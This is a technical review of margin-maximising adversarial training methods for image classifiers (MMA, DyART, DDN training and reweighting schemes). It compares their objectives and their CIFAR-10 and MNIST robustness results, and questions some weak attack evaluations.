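The theorem covers the logit-margin loss, but adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues argue that the lower-bound case also holds approximately for cross-entropy if ε is no larger than the soft margin, the distance to the soft boundary.

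Xu and colleagues measured how adversarial training with a fixed budget changes individual margins. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially, and ran a single step of adversarial training on a batch at an l∞ budget of 8/255. They used the margin's gradient to calculate how fast the boundary was moving relative to each correctly classified image. Among images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% had shrinking margins in one network and 29.4% in the other. Most of these margins were therefore not shrinking, even though the budget exceeded them. The size of the budget may not explain all of the shrinking, since an update that increases one image's margin can reduce another's.

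Ding and colleagues tracked the l2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images throughout training. At the end, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 in a network trained at a fixed ε of 2.5, compared with 20.4% in one trained with their own method. Much of this difference is probably due to misclassified images, which have a margin of zero. The network trained at ε = 2.5 misclassified 34.8% of clean test images, while theirs misclassified 17.9%. With a fixed ε of 1.0, the test error was only 16.8%, which suggests that, as the theorem would predict, the problem comes more from setting ε far above most margins than from keeping it fixed.

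### Growing the budget gradually

If a large ε fails because it exceeds the margins at the start of training, starting with a small ε should help. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising the l∞ budget ε linearly from zero to its final value over the first 50 epochs, roughly a third of the training. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Final ε | Fixed from the start | Raised gradually |
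|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 70.7% |
| 20/255 | 61.1% | 65.8% |
| 24/255 | 10.9% | 58.4% |
| 28/255 | 10.0% | 50.1% |
| 32/255 | 10.0% | 38.8% |

A network that gives the same answer to every image scores 10% when there are ten classes of equal size. The same collapse occurred on MNIST at a fixed l∞ budget of 0.45, where accuracy was 11.35%, exactly the share of test images that show the digit 1. The gradual version reached 98.89%.

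The result fits the prediction well for the start of training but less well for the end. After the network had been trained gradually to a budget of 24/255, at most 9.7% of test images had margins above that budget, yet training had not collapsed. Even at the standard budget of 8/255, more than half of the test images had margins below the budget. Once the network has learned something, raising an upper bound on the margin evidently often raises the margin too. A large budget used from the start may fail simply because an untrained network cannot find any features that survive it.

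A very large budget is not a good choice even when training starts gradually. The network that reached 24/255 gradually had a robust accuracy of 41.1% at 8/255, compared with 46.2% for the one that stopped at 8/255.

### The MMA algorithm

A single schedule for ε still treats all images alike. MMA training gives each image its own radius. The objective that Ding and colleagues start from is to minimise

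Σ max(0, d_max − d(x_i)) + β Σ J(x_j),

where the first sum runs over correctly classified images and the second over misclassified ones. J is an ordinary classification loss and β sets its weight. The cap d_max has the same role as γ in the hinge on the linearised distance.

The algorithm that they run differs from this objective in several ways. For each batch of training images, it

1. classifies the images and separates those that the network gets right from those it gets wrong;
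2. runs the AN-PGD search on each correctly classified image, starting from the radius stored for that image;
3. adds the perturbed image to an adversarial batch if the perturbation is shorter than d_max;
4. computes the total cross-entropy loss, with weight 1 on the misclassified images, 1/3 on the correctly classified images without perturbation, and 2/3 on the adversarial batch;
5. takes one gradient step on the weights.

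Misclassified images receive ordinary training. A new network gets most images wrong, so its training starts out close to ordinary. As the network improves, more images move to the adversarial batch and their radii grow without a schedule.

MMA training is much less sensitive to the choice of cap, d_max, than fixed-ε training is to the choice of ε. On CIFAR-10, one MMA network trained with d_max at 32/255, a distance that almost no image reaches, classified 84.4% of clean images correctly, while a network trained with ε fixed at 32/255 performed at chance level. Raising the cap only allows longer perturbations for images whose margins have already grown.

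**Cross-entropy in place of the margin.** The gradient of the logit-margin loss jumps whenever a different class becomes the runner-up, and Ding and colleagues found training with this loss unstable. They therefore locate the soft boundary, with β = 1 in the earlier notation, and lower the cross-entropy there. They prove that the cross-entropy gradient equals the gradient of the soft logit-margin loss multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

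On this soft boundary p is exactly one half, because the exponentials of the rival scores add up to the exponential of the correct score. Every image that the search places exactly on the boundary therefore has a factor of 1/2 and a cross-entropy of log 2, about 0.69. The substitution changes only the overall step size. At a fixed ε the factor varies widely. It is 0.99 for a perturbed image with p = 0.01 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.99, so images on which the attack succeeds dominate the update.

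MMA training does leave out the steepness in the denominator of the margin's gradient. Suppose two images have margins below the cap, and the loss at their nearest boundary points has steepness 1 and 10. Lowering the loss by the same small amount at both points adds ten times as much to the margin of the image with steepness 1. Gradient ascent on the sum of the margins would therefore give that image ten times the weight. MMA training weights the two equally, so it follows the right direction for any single image but only roughly the right one for a batch.

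The clean-loss terms, which have weight 1/3, are added to the original objective to counter the flattening of the loss described earlier. The boundary term allows that flattening because it rewards a lower loss at the boundary but not directly at the image itself. Ding and colleagues chose the weights by comparing three pairs (1/3 and 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3) in early CIFAR-10 experiments with l∞ attacks, and then used the best pair everywhere.

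Adding a loss on clean images unexpectedly reduced accuracy on them. With d_max at 32/255, it fell from 86.1% to 84.4% for one random seed and from 86.4% to 84.8% for another, while robust accuracy, averaged over eight budgets, rose by 1.4 and 0.6 percentage points. Ding and colleagues explain that a steeper loss leads to stronger attacks during training, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness. As a check on this, adding perturbations made for other networks to the evaluation cut robust accuracy at 8/255 by 7.4 percentage points for the first seed without the clean loss, and by 3.0 with it. The clean loss therefore made the network's own gradients more reliable for finding its weak points, though they still missed some.

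### How DyART follows the margin

Xu and colleagues keep the denominator. If φ is the logit margin, x̂ is the nearest boundary point and h is any smooth function of the margin R, then

∇_θ h(R) = h′(R) ∇_θφ(x̂) / ‖∇_xφ(x̂)‖_q,

where q = 2 for l2 margins and q = 1 for l∞ margins. The minus sign has gone because φ is positive for correct answers, whereas L is negative. For l2 margins and h(R) = R, this is the formula derived above.

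The l∞ case needs a separate proof because that norm has no derivative where several entries tie for the largest. If the perturbation of some pixel value were below the limit ‖δ‖ and changing it could still lower φ, the attacker could change it without increasing the l∞ length, cross the boundary and then shorten the whole perturbation. At the nearest boundary point, φ must therefore be insensitive to every value whose perturbation is below the limit. The other values all change by the same magnitude as the margin grows, so their absolute derivatives add up to the l1 norm in the denominator.

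In DyART, h is an exponential cost that falls as the margin grows and thus gives more weight to small margins, with a cut-off r₀ that works like d_max. Its total loss is the average cross-entropy on all the clean images plus a constant λ times the average cost of the soft margins. To compute the gradient, the program

- finds a nearby point on the soft boundary with 20 iterations of an adapted FAB;
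- measures the steepness of the soft logit margin there;
- multiplies the gradient of the soft logit margin with respect to the weights by h′(R) divided by that steepness.

Brooks and colleagues say the resulting updates represent how the margin changes more accurately than MMA training or the linearised distance does.

The formula is exact only at a point that is at least locally the nearest, and the search finds such a point only approximately. Xu and colleagues check that the point is close to the soft boundary and that at least nine tenths of the values at the limit have changed in the right direction. About 95% of the points pass, and the program discards the rest. It does not check that the values below the limit have almost no effect on φ, because meeting that condition would take too many iterations for training. DyART's l∞ updates are therefore also approximate, although for a different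 reason from MMA's.

It is not clear how much the denominator contributes to robustness. Comparing the complete DyART and MMA training methods cannot isolate its effect, because they also differ in the search, the value of β, and the weights on images with different margins.

Unlike MMA training, DyART cannot start from random weights. A soft margin exists only for images on the correct side of the soft boundary, and an untrained network with ten classes gets about nine in ten wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore begin with ten epochs of ordinary training, which they call a burn-in period. When the learning rate in this period was 0.1, the later training succeeded, but when it was 0.001, DyART sometimes drove clean accuracy very low, and the accuracy never recovered. Brooks and colleagues also add a burn-in period to the simpler loss on the linearised distance. That loss can handle misclassified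 images, so the burn-in is optional and is an attempt to improve the result.

### Training on DDN examples

Rony and colleagues proposed the most direct version of the idea at about the same time as MMA training. At each training step, they run the DDN attack on every image, shorten any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, and train the network with cross-entropy loss on only the perturbed images. They set ε to an l2 length of 2.4 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10.

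| | DDN training | MMA training | DyART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search per image on CIFAR-10 | 100 iterations | 10 PGD steps and 10 bisections | 20 iterations |
| Correctly classified image with a margin above the cap | Perturbed up to the cap | Clean loss only | Clean loss only |
| Misclassified image | Almost unperturbed | Clean loss | Clean loss |
| Clean loss on correctly classified images | None | Weight 1/3 | Weight 1 |
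| Accounts for steepness at the boundary | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary training first | 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 | None | 10 epochs |

DDN training doesn't need to separate right and wrong predictions explicitly. If an image is already misclassified, the attack shortens the perturbation's target length at every iteration. With a 5% reduction per iteration, a starting length of 1 shrinks to 0.006 after 100 iterations, so the network trains on practically the original image.

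When an image has a large margin, MMA training stops pushing the boundary away from it, whereas DDN training continues at distance ε. For such images, DDN training resembles adversarial training with ε below the margin, where, by the theorem, a lower bound on the margin rises. When an image's margin is below ε, DDN training uses examples near the boundary, as MMA training does. It therefore avoids the upper-bound case as long as the attack finds perturbations close to the shortest possible.

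On CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues trained a network on clean images for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for only 30 more, to save time, because each step of DDN training requires 100 iterations of the attack. Their MNIST network trained on DDN examples for all 50 epochs, so the method, unlike DyART, does not depend on a burn-in period.

Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantee of adversarial training, but point out that PGD does not reliably find the worst perturbation, so that guarantee is only approximate in practice. The gradient of the margin partly justifies their method, because it shows that lowering the loss at the nearest adversarial example moves the boundary away from the image. Ding and colleagues regard DDN training as a special case of the general MMA idea, and found that the two performed similarly against l2 attacks when d_max was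 fairly small.

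## Should a defence raise the smallest margin or the average?

The gradient of the margin shows how to push the boundary away from one image. A training set has thousands of images, and a step that enlarges one margin can shrink another, so a defence also needs a rule for weighing the margins against each other.

### Three objectives

Let d_i be the margin of training input i. The simplest rule is the one behind the SVM, which is to maximise the smallest d_i. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues wrote down a version for networks:

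maximise min d(x_i) − Σ J(x_j),

where the minimum runs over the correctly classified inputs, the sum runs over the misclassified ones and J is an ordinary classification loss. They noted that their formula for the margin's gradient applies here too, but left this "SVM-style" objective to future work because MMA training aims at the average.

If a defence aimed to raise the smallest margin in the training set, training in batches would mostly raise the smallest margin in each batch instead. Ding and colleagues trained on batches of 128 out of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the image with the smallest margin overall appears only about once in 350 steps. The smallest margin in a batch of that size is typically among the lowest few percent of all margins.

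MMA training instead minimises the total shortfall Σ max(0, d_max − d_i). Below the cap, this is the same as maximising the average margin.

DyART minimises Σ h(d_i), where h is the cost function that Xu and colleagues chose:

h(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The constant α sets how strongly the sum favours small margins, and r₀ is the cut-off.

The objectives differ in the weight they give each margin, which is how much the objective improves when that margin grows slightly. The table shows these weights for five invented inputs, with both the cap and the cut-off at 1.

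| Margin | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when maximising the smallest margin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the capped average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in the exponential sum, α = 3 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0 |

The exponential sum includes the other two as limits. As α approaches zero, the weights below the cut-off become equal. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the smallest margin, which at α = 50 has about 1,800 times the weight of the next smallest.

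These five inputs have a minimum margin of 0.05 and an average margin of 0.61. Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.1 and 40% at ε = 0.5. Raising only the smallest margin to 0.15 increases robust accuracy at 0.1 to 100% but doesn't change it at 0.5. Raising the largest margin by the same amount, from 1.5 to 1.6, adds just as much to the average but doesn't change robust accuracy at either budget. To improve robust accuracy at 0.5, a defence has to raise margins in the middle of the distribution, for instance from 0.4 to 0.55, which leaves the minimum unchanged.

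### What the cap does

Maximising the smallest margin and maximising the average margin can produce very different classifiers on the same data. Suppose a linear classifier without a bias must separate two classes of five inputs. Four inputs at (3, 0) and one at (0, 1) have label +1, and four at (−3, 0) and one at (0, −1) have label −1. Each input has the same margin as its negation, so we only need to consider the five with label +1.

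| Objective | Direction of w | Margin of the four | Margin of the fifth | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average, no cap | (1.00, 0.08) | 2.99 | 0.08 | 2.41 |
| Average capped at 1 | (0.33, 0.94) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If a linear classifier gets every input right, its average margin is w·μ/‖w‖, where μ is the mean of y_i x_i. This average is largest when w points along μ, and here the four inputs determine most of μ. Maximising the uncapped average therefore leaves the fifth input almost on the boundary. With a cap of 1, raising the four inputs' margins past 1 no longer increases the objective, so only the fifth input can improve it, and the resulting classifier is almost the SVM.

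The cap also ties the average to robust accuracy. An input whose margin is ε or less falls short of d_max by at least d_max − ε, so for any budget ε below the cap,

share of inputs with margin ≤ ε is at most (average shortfall) / (d_max − ε),

provided that misclassified inputs count as having a margin of zero. In the example with five margins and a cap of 1, the average shortfall is 0.49. At most 54% of the inputs can then have a margin of 0.1 or less, and the true figure is 20%. The bound is loose, but the uncapped average gives no such bound at all, because one input very far from the boundary can make up for any number of inputs close to it. Wu and Yu, who favour the average, also truncate each margin in their regulariser so that outliers do not dominate.

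A trainer who cares about a single budget might set the cap, d_max, just above it, but this leaves little room for margins to be smaller on test images than on training images. Ding and colleagues usually set d_max larger than the ε they would use in ordinary adversarial training.

### One image can govern the minimum

Maximising the smallest margin never sacrifices one training input for the sake of others. It also guarantees that every training input is safe at any perturbation budget below that margin, which maximising the average does not.

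A single pair of images can limit the smallest margin. Suppose two training images with different labels are a distance D apart and the network classifies both correctly. The straight line between them must leave the first image's region at some point, and the distances from that point to the two images add up to D. Neither image's margin can exceed its distance to that point, so at least one margin is at most D/2. If two near-copies of a photograph are 0.2 apart and have different labels, no network that fits both labels can have a smallest margin above 0.1.

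Once the smallest margin reaches 0.1, the SVM-style objective cannot improve further. A network whose other margins are all 0.11 scores the same as one whose other margins are all 2. Before that point, every update tries to raise the smallest margin, which may well belong to a mislabelled or ambiguous image. Ding and colleagues' version leaves misclassified images out of the minimum, so a wrong label causes this problem only after the network has learned to fit it. The soft-margin SVM deals with the same problem by penalising a margin shortfall instead of forbidding it, and MMA's hinge does much the same.

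### Does ordinary training trade one for the other?

Wu and Yu argue that ordinary training raises the minimum margin while lowering the average, and that this makes networks fragile. Their clearest evidence is the logistic regression on MNIST zeros and ones, whose minimum margin rose towards the SVM's. Its average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error reached zero. The same happened on test images, where the error never rose, so overfitting does not explain the fall. Histograms show most of the data moving closer to the boundary, and the smallest successful perturbations became harder to see.

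The margins in this experiment are exact because the classifier is linear. The result is unsurprising given the theory of implicit bias. If training starts with all weights at zero, every input has the same influence on the first gradient step, so that step points along μ, the direction with the largest average margin. Later steps turn w towards the SVM's direction. The average margin therefore starts near its maximum, so any large change after that must be a decrease.

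Wu and Yu saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the minimum margin rose while the average fell in a logistic regression for all ten classes, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network. The convolutional network on MNIST was an exception, as its average stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. Wu and Yu suspect that their estimates were too inaccurate to show a trend in such a narrow range. But Lyu and Li, who attacked an MNIST convolutional network at five stages of much longer training, also found no loss of robustness on test images.

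The CIFAR-10 curves are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they appear, partly because Wu and Yu give misclassified inputs a negative margin in the minimum but a positive one in the average. Suppose one input is correctly classified at a distance of 1 from the boundary and another is misclassified at a distance of 1. If training brings the boundary to within 0.2 of the misclassified input and leaves the other alone, the minimum rises from −1 to −0.2 and the average falls from 1 to 0.6. The curves then show a trade-off even though no input has become easier to attack. This could well have happened on CIFAR-10, where the ordinarily trained network with one hidden layer classified only 54% of test images correctly, but it cannot have happened in the logistic regression on zeros and ones after it stopped making training errors.

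The networks' margins are also estimates. For each rival class, Wu and Yu divide the score gap by its steepest slope among 51,200 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, then take the smallest ratio as the margin. By this measure, the average margin of the ordinary network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 is 0.17, so the sampled region extends about 30 times as far as the boundary. If training makes the network steeper somewhere in that region, the estimated margin can fall even though the boundary has not moved. Wu and Yu computed the estimates for only 500 images from each set, so their minimum does not cover the whole training set.

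They point out that the two margins do not conflict on a highly symmetric data set. Removing the input at (0, 1) and its negative from the linear example above also removes the conflict, because the minimum margin and the uncapped average margin are then both largest at w = (1, 0).

### What happened to the smallest margins under MMA training

MMA training aims to raise the average margin, but Ding and colleagues present its effect on small margins as one of its main advantages. They base this on the earlier comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, where adversarial training at a fixed ε of 2.5 left more l2 margins close to zero than MMA training did. Both methods raised the average, but with the fixed ε the margins of some images stayed near zero throughout training, while those of others grew past 2.5, further than the training requires. Ding and colleagues conclude that training with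 a fixed ε "gives up" on hard images and keeps enlarging the margins of easy ones.

Misclassified images probably account for much of the difference, though, and a fixed ε of 2.5 is unusually large. Ding and colleagues' measurements allow a fairer comparison. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 test images and reported quartiles as well as averages.

| Training on CIFAR-10 (l2) | Clean accuracy | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Average margin |
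|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Fixed ε = 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Fixed ε = 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| MMA, d_max = 1 | 88.4% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| MMA, d_max = 3 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 |

The network trained at a fixed ε of 2.5 has the largest average margin, but it misclassifies more than a third of the images, so few people would choose it as a defence against small perturbations.

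In MMA training, raising the cap from 1 to 3 increased the average margin by 0.24 but lowered the 25th percentile by a third. A higher cap keeps more images that are already fairly safe in the sum, where they compete with the vulnerable ones. The network also makes more errors, each of which counts as a margin of zero. These numbers do not show how much each effect contributed to the drop.

MMA training with a cap of 1 gave a slightly larger median and average margin than adversarial training at a fixed ε of 0.5, with slightly lower clean accuracy. The two tied at the 25th percentile, so using a separate radius for each image brought no visible gain among the most vulnerable quarter of the images. Ding and colleagues also chose which saved copy of each network to keep by its average margin on held-out images, so the selection favoured the average.

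No such reversal occurred on MNIST. Raising the cap from 2 to 6 increased the average margin from 2.15 to 2.76 and the 25th percentile from 1.81 to 1.84, but clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.7%.

### How DyART weighs small margins

Xu and colleagues designed DyART because they found that a step of adversarial training shrank more than a quarter of the margins that were already below 8/255. They call this "conflicting dynamics", since the decision boundary moves away from some vulnerable images and towards others in the same step.

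Their argument for the shape of h uses the speed s_i at which each margin grows during a step. The total cost falls if

Σ w_i s_i > 0, where w_i = −h′(R_i) = exp(−αR_i).

Ideally every s_i is positive, but the condition only requires their weighted sum to be positive. Suppose a step shrinks the margin of a vulnerable image at speed 1 and enlarges that of a safer image at speed 2. With equal weights of 1, the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, so the step lowers the cost. With weights of 1 and 0.4, the sum is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so the step raises the cost. A convex h gives smaller margins larger weights, so a step that shrinks them must enlarge other margins faster to lower the cost. This can still happen. If the safer image's margin grew at speed 3, the sum would be −1 + 1.2 = 0.2.

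The protection this gives depends on α. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255. Since h compares the margin directly with r₀, margins must be on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The weight then falls from 1 at the boundary to exp(−3 × 16/255) = 0.83 at the cut-off. With these weights, the harmful step in the example sums to −1 + 1.66 = 0.66, so it still lowers the loss. To halve the weight at a margin of 8/255, α would have to be about 22. On Tiny-ImageNet, a data set of small photographs, they used α = 5 and a cut-off of 32/255, which lowers the weight at the cut-off to 0.53.

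DyART's objective on CIFAR-10 is therefore close to a capped average. Xu and colleagues criticise MMA training for ignoring differences in vulnerability, but the exponential in their own objective makes the weights of images below the cut-off differ by at most 17%. DyART also divides each image's gradient by the steepness of the network at the boundary, which can easily vary by more than that from image to image. This division converts a change in the score into a change in distance, however, and is not a way of favouring small margins.

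DyART shrank fewer of the small margins than adversarial training did. Xu and colleagues ran one step of each method on the same batch, starting from the same ordinarily trained network, in which most margins were below 4/255. Of the margins below 4/255, 29.2% shrank under adversarial training and 15.3% under DyART. DyART also shrank a smaller share of the small margins when the starting network had been adversarially trained.

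The exponential is very unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. It varies by less than 5% between margins of 0 and 4/255, so it gives nearly equal weight to the images that the comparison covers. DyART also trains on points at the boundary instead of at a fixed budget of 8/255, and adds a loss on clean images. Either change could account for more of the improvement. A test with equal weights and everything else unchanged would show how much the exponential contributes. Xu and colleagues call the best choice of h an open problem.

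### Weights without distances

Other defences keep the fixed budget of adversarial training and only change the weights on the losses, giving more weight to vulnerable images. This avoids searching for the nearest boundary, but the weights depend on a substitute for the margin.

*GAIRAT* is the method of *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). It runs PGD on each image and records κ, the smallest number of steps after which the network gives a wrong answer. Training then minimises

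(1/n) Σ ω(x_i, y_i) L(x̃_i, y_i),

where x̃_i is the perturbed image from PGD and L is the loss. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, the weight ω never increases with κ, and the weights average 1. For an initial period all of them equal 1, so that training begins as ordinary adversarial training.

According to the 2020 paper, the size of the loss does not give vulnerable images enough emphasis, even though the attack raises their loss the most. The paper attributes this to a "blocking effect", in which a network trained on the perturbations with the highest loss learns to prevent high losses. It contrasts its method with MMA training, which changes the length of each image's perturbation instead of its weight.

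*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), a technical report that re-examines the method, describes κ as an approximation to the distance from the boundary. The approximation is coarse. If each l∞ step has length 2/255 and PGD starts at the image itself, an image with κ = 3 has a margin of at most 6/255. The margin could be much smaller if PGD took an indirect path, but all images with κ = 3 get the same weight.

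According to Xu and colleagues, MAIL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the logit margin instead. This margin is continuous, but it depends on both the distance to the boundary and how steeply the margin falls along the way. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 4 that falls by 20 per unit of distance, while another has a logit margin of 1 that falls by 1 per unit. If these rates are constant, the boundary is 0.2 from the first image and 1 from the second. Weights that favour small logit margins would emphasise the second image, although the first is five times as close to the boundary.

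Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 to compare MAIL with its unweighted counterpart, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness. At an l∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 77.7% both with and without MAIL's weights. At 8/255, it was 50.1% with them and 54.3% without. GAIRAT also scored below unweighted adversarial training at every budget they tested. Neither method's weights therefore improved robust accuracy even at the smallest budget, where emphasising vulnerable images ought to help most. Xu and colleagues were testing competitors of their own method, and they used only l∞ attacks. The results are stronger evidence against these two substitutes for the margin than against favouring small margins, since neither method reliably identifies which margins are small.

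## How much do these defences gain against small l2 perturbations?

Defences that maximise the margin make a network far more robust to small l2 perturbations than ordinary training does, but their advantage over adversarial training with a well-chosen fixed budget is much smaller. On CIFAR-10, this advantage is at most about one percentage point at the usual l2 budget of 0.5, and most of the gain appears at larger budgets.

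### The missing experiment

The most direct test of the SVM idea would train a deep network to increase the smallest distance from any training example to its nearest decision boundary, then measure robust accuracy under strong l2 attacks. A search found no such study. Ding and colleagues stated this objective but did not test it. Lyu and Li's experiment is indirect because it used longer training to raise the normalised logit margin. In that experiment, robust accuracy on test images hardly changed at budgets below 0.2.

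Yan and colleagues came closest in their 2019 paper, where they considered regularising only the image with the smallest margin in the whole training set. They decided against it because most images would contribute no gradient and training would take much longer. As a compromise, they used the batch rule described earlier, which on MNIST includes at most ten correctly classified images in each batch of 100.

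The first test of this used a linear classifier in two dimensions. One class lay in a narrow vertical strip at x₁ = 1, with x₂ between −2 and 4, and the other in a strip at x₁ = −1, with x₂ between −4 and 2. When all the points counted equally, the boundary was roughly perpendicular to the line between the class centres, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). When only the smallest margins counted, the boundary was vertical and the minimum margin was about 1, the largest possible. The robust accuracy of both boundaries can be calculated from the geometry, counting misclassified points as having a margin of zero.

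| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Average margin | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ = 0 (all points count) | 83% | 1.47 | 72% | 48% |
| x₁ = 0 (smallest margins count) | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

Raising the smallest margin is clearly better here against small perturbations and worse against large ones. But the example uses a linear classifier on separable data, where an SVM would find the same vertical boundary.

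For a deep network, Yan and colleagues compared the two options only by their errors on clean images. They trained a fully connected MNIST network with three penalties on the margin, tuning the settings separately for each combination. Without a regulariser, the error was 1.79%.

| Penalty | All images count | Smallest margins in each batch count |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.26% | 1.28% |
| Reciprocal, 1/(1 − t) | 1.18% | 0.97% |
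| Exponential | 0.94% | 0.90% |

With a linear penalty, concentrating on the smallest margins cut the error by almost half. With the exponential penalty, which already gives more weight to small margins, the difference was 0.04 percentage points, about the same as the variation between random seeds. Yan and colleagues suggest that restricting the penalty to small margins may help accuracy on new data more, while counting all images may help robustness more. They do not test the claim about robustness.

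They do report average margins for the restricted version. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs the same size as CIFAR-10 images, the average margins of six networks grew from 0.40–0.54 to 0.99–1.24. On CIFAR-100 they stayed at 0.23 or below. We cannot tell from an average whether the smallest margins grew, and all of these margins are DeepFool estimates.

DeepFool can exaggerate a defence's gain considerably. Rony and colleagues used DeepFool and their own DDN attack to measure an undefended MNIST network and a PGD-trained one published by Madry and colleagues. Measured by DeepFool's average perturbation length, the defence increased the margin from 1.97 to 4.96, a factor of 2.5. Measured by DDN, it increased the margin from 1.42 to 1.84, a factor of only 1.3. The Carlini and Wagner figures given earlier make such a large error less likely for Deep Defense, but they do not cover Yan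 and colleagues' 2019 networks.

### Wu and Yu's average-margin regulariser

Wu and Yu designed their regulariser to raise the average margin without attacking the network during training. It works on the features Φ(x) that feed the last layer. The training objective is to minimise

Σ loss(x, y) − λ Σ [min over k ≠ y of (w_y − w_k)·Φ(x)]₀^τ + β Σ ‖W_l W_lᵀ − I‖².

The first two sums run over the training images and the third over the network's layers. The square brackets clip the value inside them to between 0 and τ, so a misclassified image adds nothing to the margin term, and increasing an image's value beyond τ adds nothing more. The vectors w_k are the last layer's weights, scaled to length 1.

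The third sum keeps the network from stretching its inputs. If the rows of a weight matrix W_l are perpendicular and have length 1, the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. If this holds for every layer before the last, the Lipschitz constant of Φ is at most 1, and the feature-space margin is a lower bound on the input-space margin.

The bound is only approximate. The penalty encourages perpendicular rows but does not guarantee them. For convolutional layers, Wu and Yu apply it to the flattened filter, which does not fully control how much the layer stretches an image. For example, the one-dimensional filter (0.71, 0.71) has length 1 but multiplies a constant signal by 1.41. The expression in the brackets must also be divided by ‖w_y − w_k‖ to be a distance, and this length is 1.41 when the two weight vectors are perpendicular.

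The method's main attraction is its speed. According to Wu and Yu, it takes roughly as long as ordinary training, whereas PGD training multiplies the time by the number of attack steps. They also prove that, for two classes and common losses, the added term does not change which label the best classifier would choose with unlimited data.

The networks were tested with 1,000 steps of l2 PGD. The first comparison uses fully connected networks to separate the effect of the margin term from that of the penalty on stretching.

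| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Smallest ε tested | Largest ε tested | Estimated average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.2% | 89.3% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| MNIST, stretching penalty only | 96.0% | 91.1% | 34.1% | 1.36 |
| MNIST, full regulariser | 96.0% | 91.2% | 38.4% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 54.0% | 39.8% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, stretching penalty only | 50.1% | 46.2% | 32.6% | 0.45 |
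| CIFAR-10, full regulariser | 50.4% | 46.3% | 35.7% | 0.54 |

At the smallest perturbation budgets, 0.5 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the margin term adds less than 0.1 points on either data set. At the largest budgets, it adds 4.4 points on MNIST (budget 2.0) and 3.1 on CIFAR-10 (budget 0.4). Almost all of the improvement against small perturbations therefore comes from limiting how much the network stretches its inputs.

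Wu and Yu's second comparison is with other defences, all applied to the same small convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 56.5% | 37.4% | 30.2% | 28.9% |
| Deep Defense | 79.1% | 69.0% | 59.5% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| PGD training | 75.3% | 68.8% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 47.0% |
| Average-margin regulariser | 76.8% | 68.0% | 57.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

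The three defences enlarge the margin in different ways, but at a budget of 0.1 they score within one point of each other and about 12 points above ordinary training. At 0.4, Deep Defense appears to lead PGD training by more than nine points.

Wu and Yu's method also did better than a regulariser that enlarges the region around each image where a ReLU network is linear. On another CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.1 was 61.3% with their method and 49.0% with the regulariser. However, their method was already nine points ahead on clean images, with 68.4% accuracy against 59.1%.

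### Signs of a weak attack

The results at larger budgets are doubtful because PGD seems to have failed on several of these networks. The clearest case is an undefended convolutional network on MNIST, which still classified 87.5% of the test images correctly at an l2 budget of 2.0. Ding and colleagues tested 24 MNIST networks at that budget, most of them trained specifically for l2 robustness, and the best reached 77.7%. An undefended network is very unlikely to be more robust than all of them.

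Wu and Yu's own margin estimates also conflict with this result. If 87.5% of the images have margins above 2.0, the average margin must be at least 1.75, but they estimate it at 1.01. The discrepancy is much smaller for the undefended fully connected network, where the area under the robust-accuracy curve up to a budget of 2.0 is 1.03 and the estimate is 0.80. The convolutional network with only the stretching penalty has a larger estimated margin than the undefended one, 1.34, yet its robust accuracy at 2.0 is 27.0%. The penalty probably made the network's gradients more useful to the attack.

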